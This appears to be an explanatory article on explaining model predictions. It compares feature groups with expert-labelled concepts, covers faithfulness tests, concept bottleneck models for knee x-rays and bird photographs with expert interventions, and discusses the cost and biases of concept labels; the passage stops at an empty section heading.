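# Explaining model predictions with feature groups instead of expert-labelled concepts

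## Features, concepts and faithful explanations

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule it has derived from past cases, called training data. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate the risk of complications after surgery, and universities to find students who may fail a course. Many of these models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through long chains of calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. People cannot tell from those numbers why a model made a prediction. Explainable machine learning research tries to give the reason in a form people can use.

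An explanation of a model's prediction can refer to single items of data, to broad categories of those items, or to properties that experts talk about, such as a bone spur on a knee x-ray. Explaining a prediction in the experts' terms usually takes the most work, because people must first record each property in hundreds or thousands of training examples. Sorting the items into categories takes much less work. Whether an explanation based on categories is good enough depends on how accurately it describes what the model did and how much a reader can learn from it.

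### One prediction at three levels

Online courses are a convenient example because the platform logs every click. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) turned the logs of five courses into 42 weekly measurements per student and trained neural networks to predict who would pass. Suppose a student has a much shorter record. Over four weeks, the student logged in for 6, 0, 1 and 5 sessions, paused each video 0.2 times on average, and averaged 55 percent on quizzes. A model predicts a 0.80 probability that this student will fail, compared with 0.25 for an average student on the course.

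| Level | Explanation of the prediction "will fail" |
|---|---|
| Input features | Sessions in week 1: −0.02; week 2: +0.20; week 3: +0.14; week 4: +0.03; pauses: +0.05; quiz mark: +0.15 |
| Feature groups | Regularity: +0.35; video use: +0.05; assessment: +0.15 |
| Concept | Studies regularly: no |

An input feature is one item of the data a model receives, such as a session count or quiz mark in this record, or a pixel or word in other tasks. The numbers beside the features are attributions, which measure how much a feature or group contributed to one prediction. Here they add up to 0.55, the gap between this student and the average one.

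A feature group is a set of input features under one heading. Somebody decided that the four session counts belong under "regularity" for all students, and in this simple case the group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions. The heading has no value of its own, so the explanation doesn't record whether this student is regular. "Regularity mattered" could equally describe a student who logged in every evening and whom the model expected to pass. The plus sign helps only a reader who assumes that the model treats irregular study as a bad sign.

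A concept is a named property that people use to reason about a case, such as "studies regularly". It has a value for each case, which may be yes or no, or a grade such as mild or severe. A concept label is a person's or a model's record of that value for one training example. Concept bottleneck models learn from these labels to predict the concept values, then predict the answer from those values alone. If the model predicts "no" for a student whose teacher knows they study regularly, the teacher can change the value to "yes" and have the model recompute the answer. Researchers call this change an intervention.

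The same gap between name and value appears in real systems. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) groups measurements of online students under headings from research on learning, including effort, regularity and proactivity. "Proactivity" covers how far a student works ahead and how late they watch the lectures. The paper also lists the patterns that students can show under each heading, which for proactivity are "anticipated" and "delayed". A concept label would record one of those patterns for every student, whereas the grouping needs only the heading and its list of measurements. *RIPPLE* (Asadi, Swamy and colleagues, 2022) instead interprets models of student success through concepts that educators specify.

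Grouping features takes far less work than labelling concepts by hand. One course in the InterpretCC experiments had 4,012 students, and the models used 45 input features. Grouping the features takes 45 decisions, made once, while labelling a single concept would take 4,012, one for each student. A formula can sometimes replace the labeller, for instance by marking students as irregular if they had a week with no sessions. That works for tabular data on behaviour, but no such simple formula can detect a bone spur from the pixels of an x-ray.

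American credit law lets a lender explain a refusal by naming a factor without giving its value. The lender must state its principal reasons for refusing a loan, but under the official interpretation it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The applicant still knows the direction of each factor's effect, because only factors that hurt the application should be listed.

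### Why raw features are hard to read

Reporting single features avoids losing information to grouping, but readers can struggle to interpret them. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Need for Interpretable Features* when they brought models to experts in five fields. In child welfare, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression, a weighted sum that is among the most transparent kinds of model, but it had more than 400 features. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. Some were awkwardly worded, like "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others were clearly worded but still baffled the experts. One could not imagine why missing birth dates for both parents should lower a child's risk.

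In a hospital project, the team worked with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery. The model used summaries such as a patient's mean heart rate, and the clinicians found some of these harder to interpret than the original signal. Security analysts hunting for infected machines preferred raw network logs to features like the number of failed requests, because they needed to look up the particular domains a machine had contacted. Satellite operators wanted to know which sensor readings were real and which the software had filled in.

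In three of the five fields, the experts asked for more detail, specifically a link from the feature back to the data. The case for broad categories comes mainly from education, where Zytek and colleagues report that the most useful features were abstract ones such as "participation", which experts calculate from quantities like hours of video watched and homework attempts. Participation is therefore more than a feature group, because the calculation gives every student a value. An explanation can offer both broad categories and links to the data. When Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested *VBridge*, the display tool from the hospital project, all four clinicians in the study liked seeing the features arranged in a hierarchy, which spared them unnecessary detail, and they also valued the links back to the patient's record. However, medicine has no standard for building such a hierarchy.

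Even a readable feature can be ambiguous. *Predicting Performance on MOOC Assessments using Multi-Regression Models* (2016) uses the number of pauses per video as a feature, on the assumption that a student who pauses often is thinking or looking something up. But a student who never pauses may understand everything or may have stopped paying attention, and an attribution of +0.05 for pauses is not enough to tell which.

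These lessons come from one team's projects with small groups of experts. They show that features are often the obstacle, but not that grouping them removes it. Firmer evidence is scarce. Zytek and colleagues found that, of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, only 30 defined the term at all and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and information

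A broad category can also hide which feature affected a prediction. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending raises the score of black defendants. A developer could file race under "socioeconomic factors", an example Zytek and colleagues give of deliberate abuse. Every explanation would then correctly list socioeconomic factors as raising the score, but the defendant would never find out that race played a role.

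Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether faithful or not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two, giving the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of a risk score. Informativeness is how much a reader learns about which facts of the case affected the prediction, and how. Accuracy is how often the model's predictions are right. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction describes how the model made the mistake, so Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness not to use correct answers. They also want the tests to avoid human ratings, because a person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

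An explanation can be faithful to a model and still tell the reader almost nothing. A saliency map marks the parts of an image on which a network relied. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map may correctly show where the network found its evidence, but not why those pixels should indicate a dog rather than a flute. An explanation that cites only "socioeconomic factors" is uninformative in the same way.

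An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by making a specific claim that is not true of the model. Rudin considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second, simpler model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". That rule is definite and easy to understand, but it is not how the original model made its predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race.

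*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal. Utility does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking cases and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. An explanation may therefore be unfaithful even if people in a user study prefer it or do better with it.

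### Building faithfulness in, or testing for it

Developers can explain a model after training by applying a separate procedure (a post-hoc explanation), or they can make the explanation a step in the model's own computation (a built-in explanation). A model with a built-in explanation produces it together with the prediction, as Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*.

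LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, makes slightly altered copies of a student's record, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model whose weights serve as attributions. These weights describe an approximation of the original model, and other methods approximate it differently. When Swamy and colleagues applied LIME and four other post-hoc methods to the same student models, the methods disagreed about which features were important, and the results varied more between methods than between courses. This disagreement does not show which method is wrong, since the methods measure somewhat different things. But a teacher who sees only one method's output cannot know how much of it is due to the method.

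Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that provide their own explanations. One way to build such a model is to include a gate that selects which feature groups to use for each input. If the gate selects only "regularity", the part of the model that makes the prediction receives only the session counts. Swamy and colleagues therefore offer explanations stating that a student will fail "because and only because" certain categories applied.

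That guarantee is limited because the gate has to read the whole record before it can choose, and the choice can itself carry information. If the gate admitted "regularity" only for students with poor quiz marks, the marks would influence the answer without appearing in the explanation. This is called leakage, where information about the answer passes through concept scores or group choices without being part of their stated meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones. They point to attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the parts of its input, which some researchers had treated as an explanation until later studies cast doubt on it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, found a similar problem in networks that process graphs, which are data made of points and links. The explanations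 built into these networks can be less informative than formally defined ones and can conflict with accepted notions of faithfulness.

Testing means changing the input and observing the output. A removal test takes out the features named in the explanation. For the invented student, replacing the four session counts with the course averages would lower the probability of failing from 0.80 to 0.45, so the prediction did depend on them. A retention test keeps the session counts and replaces everything else. The probability would then be 0.60, so the model would still predict failure. Other tests add features back one at a time, or check whether the attributions match the size of each change.

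Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The removal and retention tests can disagree, for example, when the record contains duplicate information. Suppose it also held homework marks that closely followed the quiz marks, and the model could use either. Removing the quiz marks would barely affect the prediction, so the explanation "quiz marks" would fail the removal test. It would pass the retention test, because keeping only the quiz marks would preserve the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues do not regard either test as the correct one. The explanation could mean that the prediction depended on the quiz marks or that the marks were enough to produce it, and somebody has to settle which is meant before a test can show whether the explanation is faithful.

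The altered inputs can also be unrealistic. No real student could have quiz marks but no sessions, for example, and a model may respond oddly to data unlike anything in its training. Sun adds that removing features can remove useful context, and recommends treating these tests as specific diagnostics. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will pass every test on every input, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

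*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, uses a different standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. An observer who knows only that regularity mattered could expect a change in the student's habits to alter the prediction, but would have to guess the direction. If the observer also knew that the model recorded "studies regularly: no", and that this raised the risk, they would expect a lower risk for a student who did study regularly. By this standard, an explanation that gives only a feature group is less faithful because it is uninformative, even when everything in it is true.

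## Models trained on expert-labelled concepts: knee x-rays and birds

A model can record a value such as "studies regularly: no" only after training on cases that someone has labelled with such values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained neural networks in this way to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify birds in photographs. Researchers had already used named attributes to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but networks that went straight from image to answer soon outperformed those systems, and researchers came to expect that using human concepts would reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether this was still true of modern networks, and whether people could improve a model's answers by correcting its concept values.

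### From image to concepts to answer

Koh and colleagues write g for the part of a concept bottleneck model that predicts the concepts, and f for the part that predicts the answer from them. For an input x (here the pixels of an image), g produces one number per concept, and the predicted answer ŷ is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The numbers in the middle, ĉ = g(x), are the bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. The knee model has 10 of them, and the bird model has 112.

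The model trains on triples (x, c, y), where x is an image, c is its concept labels and y is the correct answer. An ordinary classifier needs only x and y. The concept labels are needed only during training, because the finished model predicts the concepts for a new image. Developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer so it has one unit per concept, then adding a penalty for each unit that differs from its concept label.

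### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A concept bottleneck model has two losses. L_C measures the mismatch between predicted and labelled concepts, summed over all concepts, and L_Y measures the mismatch between the predicted and correct answers. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which sums its losses over the training examples.

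| Scheme | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, L_Y(f(c), y) for f |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) for g; then, with g fixed, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) for f and g together |

In the independent scheme, f learns from the concept labels themselves, so it does not learn to allow for g's mistakes on new images. In the sequential scheme, f learns from g's predictions and can allow for those mistakes, for example by giving the bone spur score less weight if g often predicts spurs that are not there. The joint scheme also uses errors in the final answer to adjust g, so a concept score may move away from its label when that improves the answer.

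A larger λ keeps the scores closer to the concept labels. Suppose an adjustment to g would lower the task loss L_Y by 0.02 but raise the concept loss L_C by 0.10. With λ = 0.01 the total loss falls by 0.019, so training moves g towards the adjustment. With λ = 1 the total rises by 0.08, so training moves g away from it. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels lose their influence and the result is an ordinary network, which Koh and colleagues call the standard model. They chose λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds because these values gave the best answers among the settings that kept the concepts accurate.

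### Results on the two tasks

The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that runs from 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades because the recorded concepts did not distinguish them, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had graded 18 concepts, but the team dropped eight that were absent from at least 95 percent of the training x-rays. The remaining ten describe narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone at different places in the knee. Radiologists use the same signs to decide the grade.

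The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its 112 concepts are yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a bird has a particular wing colour or beak shape. Crowd workers rather than bird experts labelled the photographs, and the team gave all birds of a species the same values by majority vote.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
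| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

The bird errors are proportions, so the standard model misclassified the species in 17.5 percent of photographs and the joint model in 19.9 percent. The knee errors are root mean squared errors, which are roughly the typical distance from the correct value. For the grade, an error of 0.418 is a little under half a step on the four-step scale. Errors for the knee concepts are measured in standard deviations.

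On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. On the birds, the independent and sequential models lost more than six percentage points of accuracy, and joint training recovered most of the loss. The results probably differ because the knee grade is by definition a summary of signs like the ten concepts, while bird species differ in many details that the 112 attributes leave out. Joint training can recover some of those details by letting the concept scores differ from their labels.

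The standard model has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from probes, simple models trained afterwards to predict the concepts from its internal activity. The probes did worse than the bottleneck on both tasks. On the birds, the raw error rates understate the difference because only about one attribute in ten is present, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90 percent of the time. The F1 score is a fairer measure because it is high only if a model finds most of the attributes that are present and reports few that are absent. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probe 0.77.

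Concept labels can also improve a network without a bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as well as the species, its species error fell to 0.162, the lowest of all the models. But this network doesn't use its concept predictions to predict the species, so a user can't change the predicted species by changing them.

For the knees, the concepts also saved training data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the examples matched the standard model trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case that suggests when to expect this. Both steps are linear, the input has d numbers and there are k concepts. With ample training data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck (its error beyond unavoidable noise), divided by that of a standard model, is at most

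((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 1,000 input numbers, 10 concepts and concept noise one tenth as large as the answer noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the limit rises to about 0.5. A bottleneck therefore promises most when a few cleanly measured concepts stand in for a large input.

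In a final experiment, the team cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then changed which background went with which species for the test. The standard model's error rose to 62.7 percent, against 48.2 percent for the joint and independent bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and the background did not predict it well. The experiment favoured the bottleneck models because the team had tied the misleading backgrounds to species, not to concepts.

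### Accuracy since 2020

The bird photographs became the usual test for these models. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers published since 2020, of which 72 used the bird photographs and 6 used the knee x-rays.

Ordinary classifiers have become much more accurate on the birds. Kriuk and Sobhy (2026), in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, report 88.5 percent accuracy with small images and 90.2 percent with larger ones, compared with 82.5 percent for the standard model of 2020. Bottlenecks trained on the human attributes have not shown the same improvement. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 70.4 percent for independent training, 69.9 percent for sequential training and 73.2 percent for their own design. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 72.8 and 69.7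 percent with two other networks. All five bottleneck results are below the 80.1 percent that Koh and colleagues reached with joint training.

The gap between 73 and 90 percent overstates how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, because Kriuk and Sobhy start from DINOv2, a stronger pretrained network than the one Chen and colleagues use. Skirzyński and colleagues compare the designs under equal conditions, though on an artificial task. They generated pictures of cartoon robots and wrote the rule that decides a robot's type from its body parts. An ordinary network identified the type in 88 percent of cases and a concept bottleneck model in 84.5 percent. When the researchers corrected all the bottleneck model's concept predictions, its accuracy rose to 92 percent, above the ordinary network's.

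### Changing "bone spur" by hand

Suppose a healthy knee has an x-ray with a flaw in it, a bright smudge along the edge of the thigh bone. The part g takes the smudge for a bone spur. It gives "bone spur, inner thigh bone" a value of 2 and the other nine concepts a value of 0. Suppose also that f is a simple weighted sum:

grade = 0.1 + 0.5 × bone spur + 0.6 × joint space narrowing.

The model computes 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.1 and predicts grade 1 on the merged scale, which corresponds to grade 2 on the original scale. The original grade 2 requires a definite bone spur and is often the threshold for diagnosing osteoarthritis (*ClinNet*, 2026), so the patient would be diagnosed with it.

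A radiologist sees the 2 among the ten values, checks the x-ray and recognises the smudge. She changes the value to 0. The model keeps the other nine values and reruns f on the ten values alone, without rerunning g. The result is 0.1, which is grade 0. She has corrected the grade and learned that the supposed spur was the model's whole reason for diagnosing arthritis.

In the real knee model, f is a small three-layer network, so the effect of changing one value can depend on the other nine. Changing one value does not update the others. If the smudge had also raised the score for a spur on the shin bone, the radiologist would have to correct that score separately. The new grade describes how the model responds to a different value, not what would happen to the patient's arthritis if a surgeon removed a real spur.

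### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues measured the benefit by simulation. For each test x-ray, a program replaced predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its f had learned from true concept values, which it also received after the corrections. In the other two schemes, f had learned from g's predictions, which are distributed differently.

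Corrections can also make predictions worse. When the team trained a joint model on the knee x-rays with λ at 0.01, which gave the concept labels little weight, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The scores no longer meant quite what the labels meant, and f had learned to use them with their changed meaning.

Correcting the bird model was more complicated. Many of its attributes are alternatives, such as red wing and black wing, so the program corrected all the attributes in a group, such as wing colour, together. In the sequential and joint models, f takes unbounded scores instead of yes or no, so a true "yes" has no obvious score. The team used a score near the top of the range seen in training for "yes" and one near the bottom for "no". Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, partly because the program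 chose the groups at random. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

Choosing the order well reduces the number of corrections needed. Chen and colleagues rank concepts by how much each adds to what the higher-ranked concepts already reveal about the species. Their model's accuracy rose from 73.2 percent to 88.7 percent with the top 16 concepts corrected, and to 98.5 percent with the top 32. The gains also depend on how well the model performed before correction. In *TRACE* (2026), which assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, simulated corrections added 14 and 26 percentage points in the two test groups where the model started worst. In the group where it started best, two corrections gave nearly all the available benefit.

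Giving a model accurate information about an image can, in some cases, make a correct answer wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that raised the score of every attribute labelled as present in a bird photograph. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. The change fixed 61 percent of the errors but made about 10 percent of the correct answers wrong.

Real experts also make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who judges each robot part correctly 80 percent of the time. One correction per robot raised the bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 percent. Letting the expert revise every uncertain concept lowered it to 86.0 percent, because many of the later changes replaced right values with wrong ones.

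Studies with people have found smaller benefits than the simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model for diagnosing skin conditions. Only seven changed any concept. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Participants came to agree with the models more often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and they sometimes trusted a model that was wrong.

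*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments in which 705 participants either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. On the emails, people were right 76 percent of the time without help and 81 percent with only the model's answer. Those who also saw the concepts reached 83 percent, as did those who could change them, but this was not a significant improvement over the answer alone. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that bottleneck models help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actually use the controls. Radiologists checking for bone spurs may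 meet the last two conditions, but neither team tested radiologists.

### Why a side channel would spoil the correction

Correcting concepts cannot add one that is missing from the list. In one version of the robot task, the concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test. Even with every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model reached 85.7 percent, below the ordinary network's 88 percent.

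A tempting remedy is a side channel, a second connection that carries information from the image to f without passing through the concepts. In the knee example, the formula might become

grade = 0.1 + 0.2 × bone spur + s(x),

where s(x) is a number that the network computes directly from the pixels. If the smudge helps to make s(x) equal to 0.6, the first prediction is again 1.1. But when the radiologist sets the bone spur to 0, the result is 0.7, which still rounds to grade 1. She has removed the spur from the concepts, and the smudge continues to raise the grade through s(x), where she can neither see nor change it. Koh and colleagues reject side channels for this reason, while allowing that future designs might limit the damage.

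*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much information can pass through such a connection. The researchers trained networks to measure the joint space, grade bone spurs and detect hardened bone, which produced 50 numbers per x-ray. They then built one grader that used only these numbers and another that also received the image. They measured each grader's agreement with the recorded grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more than small ones. The grader using only the numbers scored 0.63, and the one that also received the image scored 0.84.

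Irfan and colleagues then blanked out the 50 numbers in the second grader. Its score fell by only about 0.10, so even without the measurements it did better than the grader that relied on them entirely. Blanking the bone spurs alone changed the score by less than 0.01. The side channel only partly explains this, because the system's spur grades were often wrong and added little even to the grader without the image. But without the joint space measurements, the second grader missed every knee of the most severe grade. Still, a radiologist who corrected a bone spur grade in this system could not expect the knee's severity grade to change. If it stayed the same, she could not tell whether bone spurs were irrelevant or the image had outweighed her correction.

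### What the bottleneck guarantees

Without a side channel, the model's answer depends on the input only through the concept scores. Two x-rays with the same ten scores must get the same grade, however different they look. The list of scores is therefore a built-in explanation that includes everything f used. How useful this explanation is depends on f. In the bird model, f is a single layer of weights, so anyone can look up how strongly "black wing" counts for or against each species. In the knee model, a user can only change the scores and see how the grade changes. The first part of the model, g, is as hard to interpret as any other image network.

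A concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. Training rewards g for matching the concept labels, so g can use any pixel pattern that correlates with a label. The scores can also carry extra information about the answer, which is the leakage described earlier. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, built a bird model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, so they could check where the evidence came from. Among the cases they checked, the patch was close to the right part of the bird in 80 percent for head concepts but 18 percent for body concepts, for which it was often on the head instead. All birds of a species had the same labels, so the model could predict belly colour by recognising the species from its head.

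Correcting such a score may not have the intended effect. If f has learned from scores of this kind, it uses the belly score as evidence about the species in general, while the person correcting it has judged only the belly. Koh and colleagues recommend checking concept accuracy on images held back from training before relying on interventions, but warn that the check can mislead when those images share the training set's coincidences. The model that Saralajew and colleagues examined would have passed this check, since it predicted 90 percent of the concept labels correctly.

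## The cost and reliability of concept labels

The bird model that predicted belly traits from birds' heads was trained on labels that described the belly identically for every bird of a species. The meaning of a concept score therefore depends on how people made the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues say labels are also the main obstacle to building concept bottleneck models, because they are expensive and few datasets have them.

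### Who does the labelling, and how much there is

People choose the concepts, name them, decide which values each can take, and record each concept's value for every training example. They do the first three jobs once, but the number of values they have to record grows with both the number of examples and the number of concepts.

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of skin diseases labelled with terms that dermatologists already use to describe what they see. A plaque, for instance, is a raised area more than 1 cm wide but less than 1 cm high. Two dermatologists picked 48 such terms. One dermatologist with six years' experience then marked each term as present or absent in each of 3,230 photographs.

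| Dataset | Examples × concepts | Values to record | Who recorded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11,788 × 312 | about 3.7 million | Crowd workers |
| Knee x-rays | 36,369 × 10 | about 364,000 | Radiologists |
| Skin diseases | 3,230 × 48 | about 155,000 | One dermatologist |

Daneshjou and colleagues note that radiologists recorded the detailed signs only for x-rays above a certain severity, so the knee figure overstates the number of human readings. The skin figure includes every absent sign, which the dermatologist could leave unmarked.

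Nearly two thirds of the bird judgements and more than half of the skin judgements concerned concepts that the models never used. Koh and colleagues kept only 112 of the 312 bird attributes, mainly because the others were typical of too few species. Daneshjou and colleagues trained only on skin signs that appeared in at least 50 photographs, which left 22 of the 48. It is hard to know which concepts will be too rare before labelling the data.

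Published figures on time and pay come mostly from related kinds of labelling. *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023) reports that a pathologist needed 5 to 10 seconds to describe one small patch of a tissue image. Describing all 15 million patches in the paper's collection would take about 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors took 2.54 minutes to answer each question about clinical trial reports and earned $13.88 an hour, or 58 cents an answer. Checking an answer cost another 27 cents.

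Crowd workers can be much cheaper than specialists. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that crowd workers labelling skin tone were paid about $6 an hour in India and $19 in Hungary, while expert photographers received up to $500 for two half-hour surveys. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers took a median of 46 seconds to check an image for 32 concepts, or about 1.4 seconds per concept. At that pace, the bird judgements would take roughly 1,500 hours and cost about $18,000 at the study's rate of $12 an hour. But those workers noticed only 57 percent of the concepts present.

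### What random errors do to a model

Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that researchers use most often for concept bottleneck models. Six had labels with annotator errors or uncertainty, and eight had concepts that are partly a matter of opinion.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of labelling errors by adding more of them. They flipped each yes-or-no bird label with a fixed probability, trained a model on the altered labels, and then simulated a user who corrects every concept.

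| Labels flipped | Species accuracy | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | about 58% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | about 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Small error rates do so much damage partly because most bird attributes are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a red wing. If 10 percent of the labels are flipped, 90 of those 100 photographs keep the label "present" and 90 of the other 900 gain it, so half of the "present" labels are wrong. Accuracy also fell unevenly across concepts. About 23 percent of them lost more accuracy than the average, and for 189 of the 200 species these included the five concepts that most influenced the prediction.

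At the highest error rate, even correcting every concept left the model less accurate than a model trained on clean labels and given no corrections. The label errors had also distorted the weights that connect concepts to species, and correcting concept values does not change those weights.

Label errors do less harm on other tasks. Flipping 30 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on a dataset of 50 animal species, compared with 51 for the birds. Better training can reduce the harm slightly. Park and colleagues used a method that favours networks whose predictions change little when their internal numbers change slightly, and accuracy on the birds with 20 percent of labels flipped rose from 50.4 to 54.2 percent. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different concept loss also preserved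 more of the concepts' quality.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Human errors are often less random than this. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it can look violet or dusky. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the SkinCon labels of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients with the same disease. The odds that a photograph had the label "redness" were 0.17 times as high for dark skin. If half of the light-skinned patients with some disease had the label, only about 15 percent of the dark-skinned patients would. The odds of labels for darkened and lightened patches of skin were 6.2 and 4.5 times as high for dark skin, respectively.

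Li and colleagues trained a model on these labels, and it repeated the pattern on new photographs, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness, although it never received the patients' skin type. A doctor who saw "redness: absent" in the model's explanation could have no reason to object, because the redness is just as hard for the doctor to see in the photograph.

Daneshjou and colleagues had checked their labels, but not in a way that would catch missed signs. A second dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6 percent of the marked signs. Because the reviewer judged only those signs, any that the first dermatologist had missed would not lower the figure. Two other dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94 percent of the time. That figure is less reassuring if it counts agreement that a sign is absent. The photographs in the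 first check each had about three of the 48 signs marked, so someone who marked nothing would agree about 93 percent of the time.

Software that searches for wrong labels did not solve the problem either. One common method flags a label that differs from the prediction of a model trained on the other examples. If that model has learned to miss redness on dark skin, its predictions will match labels that omit it. Li and colleagues tested three such detectors on photographs without a redness label, using dermatologists' written captions to find possible omissions. All three did worse than a simple rule based only on how often each disease had the label. The common method also flagged existing redness labels three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, so deleting the flagged labels would have removed more redness labels from photographs of dark skin.

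Li and colleagues cannot tell which individual labels are wrong. Their cleaned dataset has only 242 photographs of dark skin, and checking the captions did not confirm that the missing labels were omissions. Some of the differences in pigment may be real, because inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin. Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure for all patients would hide the difference.

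### The 2026 audit of the bird labels

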